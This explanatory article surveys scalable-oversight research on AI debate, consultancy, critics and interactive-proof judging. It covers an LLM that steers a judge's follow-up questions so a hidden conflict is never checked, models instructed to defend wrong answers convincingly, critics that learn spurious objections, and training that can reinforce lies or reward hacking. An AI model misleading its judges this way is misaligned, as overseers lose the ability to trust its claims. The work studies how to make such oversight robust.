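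In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's work, and the stronger model revises it. The critic only has to suggest a useful direction, not solve the problem or give a verdict. During training, the strong model improved on tests of instruction-following and science questions. But the method first filters out poor critiques, so whoever designs the filter also controls which critiques are used.

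### A judge who picks the checks

Splitting a task and checking every part takes too many judgments, so the judge may prefer to pick a few checks. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when the judge can trust the result. In their setup, a single large language model (LLM) defends a claim and the judge questions it, much as in consultancy, where one expert argues for an answer without an opponent.

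Their example is a conference organizer who asks an LLM for a schedule. The LLM claims that its schedule has no conflicts. Before asking anything, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule has to meet. For instance, Lee's keynote must not overlap with Lee's panel. The LLM can't influence this list, so it has no control over how the claim splits. The review then goes like this:

1. The organizer picks a requirement and asks the LLM for the relevant entries and a comparison of the times.
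2. He compares the reply with the original records.
3. If the check fails, he rejects the schedule immediately.
4. If it passes, he increases an evidence score, which starts at 1. He accepts the schedule when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that he will tolerate.
5. If he reaches a fixed limit on the number of rounds first, he rejects the schedule.

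He may also ask for explanations. They use up rounds but add no evidence.

Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/\bar{q}$, where

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q).$$

Here $c$ is the lowest chance that the organizer carries out a check correctly, and $q$ is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check. So $\bar{q}$ is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes when he sometimes makes mistakes. The proofs behind doubly-efficient debate treat human answers as the standard of truth, whereas this protocol allows for a person getting a check wrong.

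For $\delta = 5\%$, the score has to reach 20. If the claim is false, the score grows by a factor of $1/\bar{q}$ with probability at most $\bar{q}$ and otherwise falls to zero, so on average it never rises. A gambler who starts with one coin and never has the odds in his favour has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. By the same reasoning, the organizer accepts a bad schedule at most 5% of the time, whatever the LLM outputs.

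### How an answer can steer the next question

This guarantee requires a reliable value of $q$. If the list has 20 requirements and the organizer picks one at random, a bad schedule fails a correct check at least one time in 20, so $q = 0.95$. But few people would naturally pick their questions to an LLM at random; they follow up on whatever looks suspicious.

Suppose the only conflict is between Lee's two sessions. The organizer asks about a room, and the LLM mentions that one session there ends at the minute the next one starts. The rules allow this, but it looks odd, so he asks about the next session in that room, and the one after that. The replies are all accurate and every check passes, but Lee never comes up. The organizer picks each question, but the LLM's answers influence what he picks. If he counted these as random checks, he would accept the schedule even though they could never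 have exposed the conflict.

Zhang and colleagues allow follow-up questions, but the organizer fixes a probability $\lambda$ before each round. With that probability, he draws a requirement at random from the full list, and otherwise he asks whatever he likes. The LLM's earlier statements can't make the draw less likely to land on Lee. Because the LLM sees only the question, it can't tell whether the question came from a draw, so it can't reserve careful answers for random draws. Even if the follow-up questions never catch anything, a bad schedule fails a correct check with probability at least $\lambda/20$.

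If the organizer decided whether a draw counted after seeing it, this protection would disappear. He might draw Lee's requirement, remember the curious room, and ask about that instead.

Allowing follow-up questions makes each pass weaker evidence. At $\lambda = 1/2$, a pass counts for about half as much as when every question is random, so the organizer needs about twice as many passes. The rule gives no extra credit for a follow-up, even one that was far more likely than a random question to find a conflict. The LLM can still make the checks harder to carry out, for example by presenting accurate records in a confusing way, so the value of $c$ has to allow for this.

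### Twenty requirements, one of them violated

If every question is random and the organizer never makes a mistake, a schedule that violates one of its 20 requirements passes $n$ checks with probability $0.95^n$. This probability falls below 5% at 59 checks.

If he carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, $\bar{q}$ rises to 0.9505 and he needs 60 checks. A schedule without any conflicts now has to pass all 60. If every mistake leads to a rejection, the chance of that is

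$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55.$$

The organizer would reject almost half of all good schedules. (An honest LLM can fail as well. If it gives an adequate reply only 99% of the time, the figure falls to 30%.)

More checks make him less likely to accept a bad schedule but more likely to reject a good one. If he wants good schedules to pass at least 80% of the time, he can make at most 22 checks, far fewer than the 60 he needs to stay within his limit on accepting bad ones. To meet both targets, he could make no more than about one mistake in 265 checks.

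Random checks are a poor method for a list this short. If he checked each of the 20 requirements once, a bad schedule would pass at most 1% of the time and a good one would pass 82% of the time. Random draws repeat some requirements and miss others. They are useful only when the list is too long to finish or when a false claim must contain several errors.

| Fewest requirements a bad schedule violates | Random checks needed | Chance that a good schedule passes |
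|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 60 | 55% |
| 2 of 20 | 29 | 75% |
| 5 of 20 | 11 | 90% |
| 10 of 20 | 5 | 95% |

The debate protocol of Li and colleagues depends on robust arguments in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also work through a longer list. Ten sessions give 100 requirements, with one availability check per session and two checks for each of the 45 pairs. The organizer is right 90% of the time and draws a random requirement in one round out of five. To keep false acceptance below 5%, he would need 1,663 passed checks, or 332 if every question were random. With a limit of 20 rounds, he can never accept a schedule, even a good one.

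### When smaller checks are worth the trouble

Splitting a review can still help if each part is much easier to check than the whole. In another example from the same work, an LLM multiplies two 20×20 tables of numbers (matrices), $A$ and $B$, and claims that the product is $C$. The judge can multiply them himself, which takes 15,600 additions and multiplications. Or he can use a test by Rusins Freivalds, in which the judge picks a random column $t$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$. This takes 2,340 operations. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

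| | Limit on accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones. The full multiplication would expose every wrong product if the judge made no mistakes, but he makes too many to meet the first target. The random tests meet both targets.

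This result depends on assumptions about how a task's mental load affects the judge's reliability. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it also meets both targets, with 3.4% and 96.6%. They offer the formula as an illustration and have no human data to support it. The judge would also do the arithmetic with a computer, so this is not a typical case of human review.

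### Simulations with models in both roles

No people took part in the simulations either. An LLM gave an answer with supporting subclaims, and a second, usually smaller LLM played the judge. The judge could accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest part. Zhang and colleagues asked whether answers were more likely to be right when the judge accepted them and the first LLM had never changed them.

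They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The results below show how many of the first model's right and wrong initial answers the judge accepted unchanged.

| Test | Answering model and judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 |
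| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 |

On the science test, the first two judges accepted far more right answers than wrong ones. The third saw only eight wrong answers, too few to tell. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was correct. Haiku had the same right to challenge in both tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that on the harder questions it may have lacked the knowledge to check the claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

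They also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198. When they also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference small enough to be chance. These tests cover only two ways of deceiving a judge, whereas the theorem covers all of them.

The theorem doesn't apply to these judges because they made no random checks, kept no evidence score, and could accept an answer without asking anything. The simulations therefore show how models behave when they choose their own questions, but they don't estimate $c$ for a human judge.

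Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which three groups of people review the same claims with the same total effort. The first group would check each claim in a single pass. The second would make smaller checks using a fixed, indexed set of evidence, and the third would make the same smaller checks but request the evidence from the LLM. Comparing the first two groups would measure the benefit of smaller checks, and comparing the last two would measure the benefit of being able to request evidence.

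## Experiments that change who may ask, choose sides or concede

A protocol can let the judge ask questions, let an expert choose which answer to defend, give that expert an opponent, or let the two experts settle their disagreement. Researchers have tried all four with human or model judges, though seldom one at a time. Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, where the expert has no opponent.

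### Stories that the judge could not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline. Julian Michael describes the experiment in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team as experts. The experts had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and a judge who hadn't read it had to choose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters could show the judge verified quotes from the story. In consultancy, a single expert argued without an opponent and had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

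Judges were significantly more accurate with two debaters, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the experts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges again did better with debate. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, whereas in consultancy stronger experts made them less accurate. Michael warns that the model judge in those consultancies chose the expert's answer about 90% of the time, so much of the contrast may be due to that one judge's tendency to agree.

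When the judge can't read the story, an opponent can help by quoting the passage that the other side left out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the story too. Some of the early benefit therefore came from showing the judge extra text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) removed that source of benefit in parts of *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, where weaker models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

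### An opponent for the expert

People have since judged debates on questions where they lack knowledge but nobody withholds a document from them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten less familiar scientific topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements on one topic, for instance:

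- The United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market.
- The United States paid for exploratory research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable.

The participant either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, then chose again. Both formats had three rounds.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
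| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at the start | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

Lone consultants corrected judges about as often as debaters did. Of the judges who started with the wrong answer, 41% changed to the right one after a consultancy and 35% after a debate. But judges who started with the right answer gave it up far more often after a consultancy (44%) than after a debate (11%). Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although they became slightly less accurate.

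The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but that group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With samples this small, the nine-point gap between the final accuracies could easily be chance. The main evidence for debate here is how people changed their minds.

Carro and colleagues let consultancy judges question the expert but gave debate judges a finished transcript, so it is also hard to attribute the whole difference to the opponent.

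### Questions from the judge

If questions help a judge, this difference should have favoured consultancy, but judges gained nothing from consultancy. That doesn't prove that questions are useless. To find out, researchers would have to run the same consultancies without questions, or let the debate judges ask some.

In preliminary runs, Elasky and colleagues let a model judge ask questions between rounds. They found no significant effect on accuracy, which they say agrees with Khan and colleagues' result, and they left questions out of their main experiments.

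One possible reason is that a judge who doesn't understand the subject doesn't know what to ask. Barnes had a similar worry about the human judges at OpenAI, as did Zhang and colleagues about their model judge. A fairer test would give some judges a list of useful questions and let others think of their own. If only the first group improved, it would mean that the right to ask is valuable but judges have trouble using it.

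### Assigned and chosen sides

In the supersonic example, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, although Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. It argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The model probably wouldn't have given this answer if someone had asked it the question directly.

Such assignments make consultancy look weak. Suppose a judge believes the consultant 90% of the time, whatever the consultant says. If the researchers assign the right answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is

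$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 50\%.$$

If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge's accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%.$$

The judge hasn't become any better at checking. He is equally gullible in both cases, but the expert misleads him less often.

Assigning sides probably caused much of the harm that Carro and colleagues found in consultancy, since half of their consultants had to defend a false statement. The COVID-19 results fit this explanation. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their initial beliefs.

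Fabien Roger (2024) proposed *open consultancy*, in which the expert chooses its own answer instead of being assigned one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews these comparisons and mentions later criticism of assigned consultancy as a benchmark. Which version is the better baseline depends on the purpose. Open consultancy resembles asking a mostly honest model for advice, while assigned consultancy tests what happens if the model argues for a falsehood as readily as for the truth. An opponent can contribute much more when the answer is assigned.

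Debaters can choose their sides too. Kenton and colleagues let one debater choose an answer and made the other oppose it. Elasky and colleagues also let the second expert agree with the first.

### A critic who is free to agree

In this protocol, a proposer solves a problem and argues for the solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether the solution is right and explains why. Each then makes a second speech, and neither may switch sides. Both can win, so the game isn't zero-sum. A weaker model reads everything and accepts or rejects the solution. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic.

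The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed solution, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts all of them scores 74% on accuracy but only about 43% on macro-F1.

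| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant and the two small changes are not. In the three pairings with large gains, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. This would matter in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for it.

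The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the Qwen judge's performance without a critic and reduced the gain to 7.3 points.

A critic also adds text and computation, so Elasky and colleagues tried a second independent consultant instead. This did not close the gap with debate, but they ran the control on only two of the coding pairings, and one of those showed no gap in the first place.

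The second round of speeches, in which the proposer could reply, made no measurable difference, at least when the judge gave a single verdict that wasn't used for training. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as those who read the rebuttals, and in the successful pairings their verdicts agreed in 94–99% of cases. The benefit came from having a second expert check the solution independently.

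### When a judge can use a critic

In every successful pairing, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was without help, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge.

Those two judges also did less work of their own once there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had verified it. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67–82% in the two versions of consultancy and 16–31% in the two versions of debate. The model often just summarized the critic's opinion. In the successful pairings, judges verified 78–100% of their correct verdicts.

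With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were also within three points of the critic's. A judge who copied the critic's opinion would match its score exactly, so a useful control would be to show the judge only the critic's "agree" or "disagree", without its argument. If the gain remained, the critic's freedom to choose a side would explain more of it than the critic's arguments do.

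The critic's freedom to agree is an important difference from the debates of Carro and colleagues, because it makes disagreement evidence that something is wrong. When the rules assign one debater to each statement, the debaters always disagree, so the judge can learn only from the quality of their arguments.

### Human judges and model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models, which they asked for an answer before and after reading.

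| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with consultancy, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% afterwards.

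The most likely explanation is that the models already knew most of the facts from their training data. Human judges could learn from a debate that Concorde had existed, but a model that knows this has little to gain from the honest debater and can still be misled by the dishonest one. Model judges have benefited from debate when they couldn't know the answer in advance, as with the hidden stories.

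Carro and colleagues tried to give the models something to unlearn by instructing some of them to start from a false belief about the topic. Sonnet's response to this depended on the protocol:

| What the instructions told Sonnet to believe | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92.0% → 75.0% |
| A falsehood | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

After a debate, Sonnet moved slightly further towards the belief it had been given. After a consultancy it moved towards 50%, as expected of a judge that often defers to a lone expert who is wrong half the time. But Sonnet had only been instructed to take on the belief, which isn't the same as holding it. The prompt told it to answer from a certain perspective and also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons, so part of the result may reflect how it weighed two conflicting instructions. Other models responded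 differently. When given false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate.

The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may be too close to the debaters to learn from them and that the smallest models may be too weak to evaluate their arguments. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was far weaker than the debaters or was the same model. This explanation is tentative because Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap separately from the judge. People and models also differ in ways other than ability. For example, a model trained mainly to answer questions may have had little practice at judging arguments.

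Most of the models finished with far higher accuracy than the people, who learned more from the debate because they knew less at the start. The results therefore don't show that people are better judges than models.

### Experts who may concede

The opponents in a debate have to keep disagreeing even if one of them notices a mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets them concede.

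They give the example of a puzzle in which one has to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. The question asks for the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 said 3/7, because

$$\left(3 + \tfrac{3}{7}\right) \times 7 = 24.$$

GPT-4o answered 6, from 3 + 3, and had to defend this answer through five rounds of debate. It never found a solution that used the 6, and it acknowledged that its opponent's solution was valid, but still argued that 6 was better because it avoided fractions.

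Under *disagreement resolution*, the two experts read each other's reasoning, list the points where they conflict and say who has the stronger case on each. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The process ends when they agree or after five turns, and a judge gives the verdict.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On each question, two expert models had independently given different answers, one of them correct. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, saw the same questions as the experts but were much worse at answering them.

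| Who or what produced the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent consultancies | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better expert in each pair, alone | 64.6% |

A coin flip between the experts' two answers would score 50%, so the debates did not help these judges choose. Letting the experts decide the answer worked better in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and test. But an overseer who knew which expert was generally better, and always believed that expert, would have done slightly better than that.

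### Who decides when the experts agree

The judge contributed very little to the 62.1%, and in practice the experts controlled the verdict. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the experts agreed on 607 questions, and the judge accepted their answer on 605 of them, although its instructions allowed it to overrule them.

This is an advantage when the judge is weak and the experts are trying to be right. With stronger judges, disagreement resolution lost its advantage, and debate did about three points better. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts generally follow their instructions and reason honestly. This judge would not have challenged two experts who agreed on a falsehood.

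Even honest experts can talk each other out of the truth. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right about 38% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude had discussed their answers, and about 57% of the time when the two had argued independently. Claude alone was right on 64% of these questions. Across the tests, GPT-4o adopted the other answer in 86% of its moves and Claude did so in 46%. (If both concede in the same turn, they merely swap answers and the disagreement continues.)

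One expert in each pair was usually better, so the discussions might have worked simply by making the weaker one defer. Jiang and colleagues checked this with a balanced sample in which each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. Judges were right 60–77% of the time on GPQA and SuperGPQA, so the experts must have exchanged some useful information about individual questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right 34–52% of the time, no better than choosing an expert at random.

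Disagreement resolution differed from debate in more than the permission to concede. The experts had instructions to look for errors in their own reasoning instead of defending it. The judge received their final reasoning and a note on whether they agreed, whereas a debate judge read the whole exchange. An experiment could isolate the effect of allowing concessions by giving both groups of experts the same cooperative instructions and forbidding one group to change its final answer. The judge would have to receive the same kind of summary from both groups.

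Carro and colleagues let judges settle disagreements among themselves, with similarly uneven results. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges from different models did not have to agree, and discussing the case raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had different personas, which may explain some of the improvement. Discussion after a debate barely changed people's accuracy, which stayed at 62–63%.

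### A test of who picks the subclaim

None of these experiments changes only who picks the subclaim. Their judges assess a complete answer, and no rule requires them to follow a tree of subclaims down to one small part of it. The OpenAI team did change who picks the subclaim when it revised its rules, but it also changed other rules and published no comparison of the verdicts.

For a clean test, researchers could write the arguments in advance as trees. Each claim would split into five subclaims, and each of those into five more, with answers already attached to all of them. Half of the trees would support true claims and contain no errors. The other half would support false claims, and each would contain one false answer among its 25 leaves, which would also make the answer above it false. The researchers would then have a challenger or the judge pick a path through the same trees, or pick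 one at random.

A lottery with equal odds would reach the false leaf 4% of the time. A challenger who picked correctly 80% of the time at each level would reach it in 64% of debates. The experiment should measure the judge's verdict on that leaf separately, because a protocol can fail either when the debate never reaches the error or when the judge sees it but doesn't recognize it.

The judge also shouldn't know who picked the path. If he knew that a challenger had chosen a leaf, he might treat the choice as evidence against that leaf, much as a critic's disagreement is evidence in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues. The researchers would have to vary what the challenger knows. He might know where the error is, know only that there is one, or not know whether the claim is true.

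The prover can't simply take over choosing subclaims in this design, because a dishonest prover would always choose a true one. Prover-estimator debate prevents this with the estimator's probabilities and a system of rewards, so testing it means changing several rules together.

A small study would clearly show the differences between an informed challenger and a lottery, but smaller effects would require a larger one. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 64% to 54%, a study would need about 380 debates in each group, four times as many as in the human debate experiment by Carro and colleagues.

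## What the allocation of choices means for training

The experiments on who may ask questions, choose sides or concede kept the debaters fixed. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, and training changes the debaters after each debate by making whatever earned a reward more likely. A proof that honesty is the best strategy is therefore useful only if training can find that strategy and keep to it.

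### Learning against an opponent who is also learning

Honesty is easiest to learn if it is a dominant strategy, because it is the best reply even to the clumsy opponents that appear early in training. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, honesty is best for the leader only because the follower will adapt to whatever she does. Li and colleagues count this difference in favour of their protocol, in which Bob draws a subclaim by a fixed rule, whereas in prover-estimator debate he needs different probabilities against different provers. They write, without citing experiments, that training for a dominant-strategy equilibrium is much more stable and tractable in practice.

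A small invented game shows what can go wrong. Alice can be honest or tell one of two kinds of lie, and Bob can prepare for either kind. The table gives Alice's reward, and Bob's is the negative of hers.

| Alice | Bob prepares for the first lie | Bob prepares for the second lie |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 1 | 1 |
| Tells the first lie | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tells the second lie | 1.5 | 0 |

If Alice commits first and Bob then adapts, either lie earns her nothing. Choosing between them at random earns her at most 0.75, so she is honest. But suppose the trainer improves one player at a time, starting with an Alice who tells the first lie. Bob learns to prepare for it, so Alice switches to the second lie and earns 1.5. Bob adapts again, and she switches back. This can continue indefinitely without Alice becoming honest.

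Bob could end the cycle by preparing for each lie half the time. But once Alice is honest, his reward is the same whatever he prepares for, so he has no incentive to keep to an even split. If he drifts into preparing for one lie more than two-thirds of the time, Alice again does better by telling the other lie than by being honest.

Under the fixed rule, Bob has nothing to learn, so Alice trains against an opponent that never changes.

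### One loss in 64 debates

An opponent that never changes can still provide a poor training signal. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, the lottery may catch a lie in only one debate out of 64. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, an honest Alice averages 1 and a lying Alice can average 63/64, or about 0.984. If the trainer runs eight debates about a false answer, Alice has about an 88% chance of winning them all. When she does, the algorithm reinforces the lie as strongly as it would have reinforced the truth.

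For training to favour honesty, honest play also has to be almost perfect. Suppose Alice tries to be honest but still loses 5% of her debates, for example because she sometimes miscounts and her answers don't support her claim. She averages 0.95 and loses more often than the liar, so training favours the lie, even with a heavier penalty for losing. The guarantee applies only if Alice makes no such mistakes.

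Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness. With the same $\rho$ and depth, the average reward for honesty may be only $1/256$, while the reward in the last round of a single debate can be as large as 1.

A challenger who knows where the flaw is would catch the lie every time, which is a far stronger signal. Training could use both methods, with the challenger picking in half of the debates and the lottery picking in the rest. A lie would then lose at least one debate in 128 even if the challenger never found the flaw, and more than half of them if he always found it. The challenger would be learning too, but he could never reduce the chance of catching a lie below one in 128.

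### Rewarding the verdict or the steps

A trainer can reward a model for its final result (*outcome supervision*) or for the quality of the steps that led to it (*process supervision*). Rewarding only the verdict gives all of a debater's moves the same reward. If Alice wins a debate after giving 297 answers, training reinforces all of them, including any false ones that Bob didn't draw.

Outcome supervision has worked well for questions with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took language models from poor results to near-perfect scores in mathematics competitions with numerical answers within a year. But these models still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct. A right answer can follow from wrong reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to compare with a key.

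Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore trained models for three jobs:

1. A verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. The closer its score is to a mathematician's, the higher its reward.
2. A meta-verifier checks whether the problems on the list exist and whether they justify the score. Its training data are mathematicians' ratings of such lists.
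3. A generator writes a proof, then lists its problems and scores it as a verifier would.

The second job exists because a verifier could give a bad proof the right low score for an invented reason. Rewarding only the score would again be outcome supervision, this time of the verifier. Shao and colleagues multiply the verifier's reward for the score by the meta-verifier's rating of the list, so an invented reason can reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the scores stayed as accurate as before, although the meta-verifier itself rated the lists.

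If the generator keeps to the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. If the verifier is right and a sound self-assessment gets $m = 1$, the possible rewards include:

| The proof | The generator's assessment | Reward |
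|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, with the real flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

Admitting an error therefore earns about a quarter of the full reward, whereas in a zero-sum debate, a prover who admits that her opening claim is false loses. The verifier is rewarded for scoring accurately, not for defeating the prover, so it has no incentive to attack a sound proof.

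Human control over the process shrank as training went on. Several verifiers examined each new proof, and meta-verifiers voted on the problems they reported. In the last two rounds of training, these votes replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts.

With many attempts and revisions per problem, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. These results show that training with critics can produce very good proofs, but they don't measure how much better it is than outcome supervision of the same model. The method falls between outcome and process supervision, since the generator receives one score for the whole proof instead of a reward for each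 step.

Asking for steps isn't enough on its own. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model write its solutions as short numbered steps, while a judge still rewarded it for the final answer. The model's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than it did without the steps. They suspect that the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics.

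### What happens when debaters train

A reward based on the judge's verdict can still be traced to a single move. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate about stories that the judge couldn't read. On each of its turns, the model wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each version and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

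The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters trained. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge's accuracy was:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A debate | 77% |
| Two consultants side by side, neither of whom saw the other's speeches | 75% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
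| One consultant | 68% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. Replies to the opponent added little, and one round of debate worked as well as two.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so their training could improve the arguments but not the choice of answer. In the newer experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem and Bob criticizes her solution. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, isn't updated during training. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If she gets six of the votes, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

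| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with an answer key. That gain of two points is small, and it comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one. After accuracy peaked, it fell in the runs without a critic but held steady in the runs with one. This difference matters more than the gain, because a trainer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop there.

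Kenton and colleagues also mention a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Trained debaters may generally learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words.

Instructions had little influence on what the debaters learned in the end. In most runs, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because his reward was always one minus Alice's. Alice also learned to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and her accuracy recovered to a similar peak. This is encouraging, but as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, prompted misbehaviour is a mild test compared with misbehaviour that a model has learned.

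They also trained Bob separately with the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of what he knew. So a challenger who can find the error may still fail to earn a reward for pointing it out.

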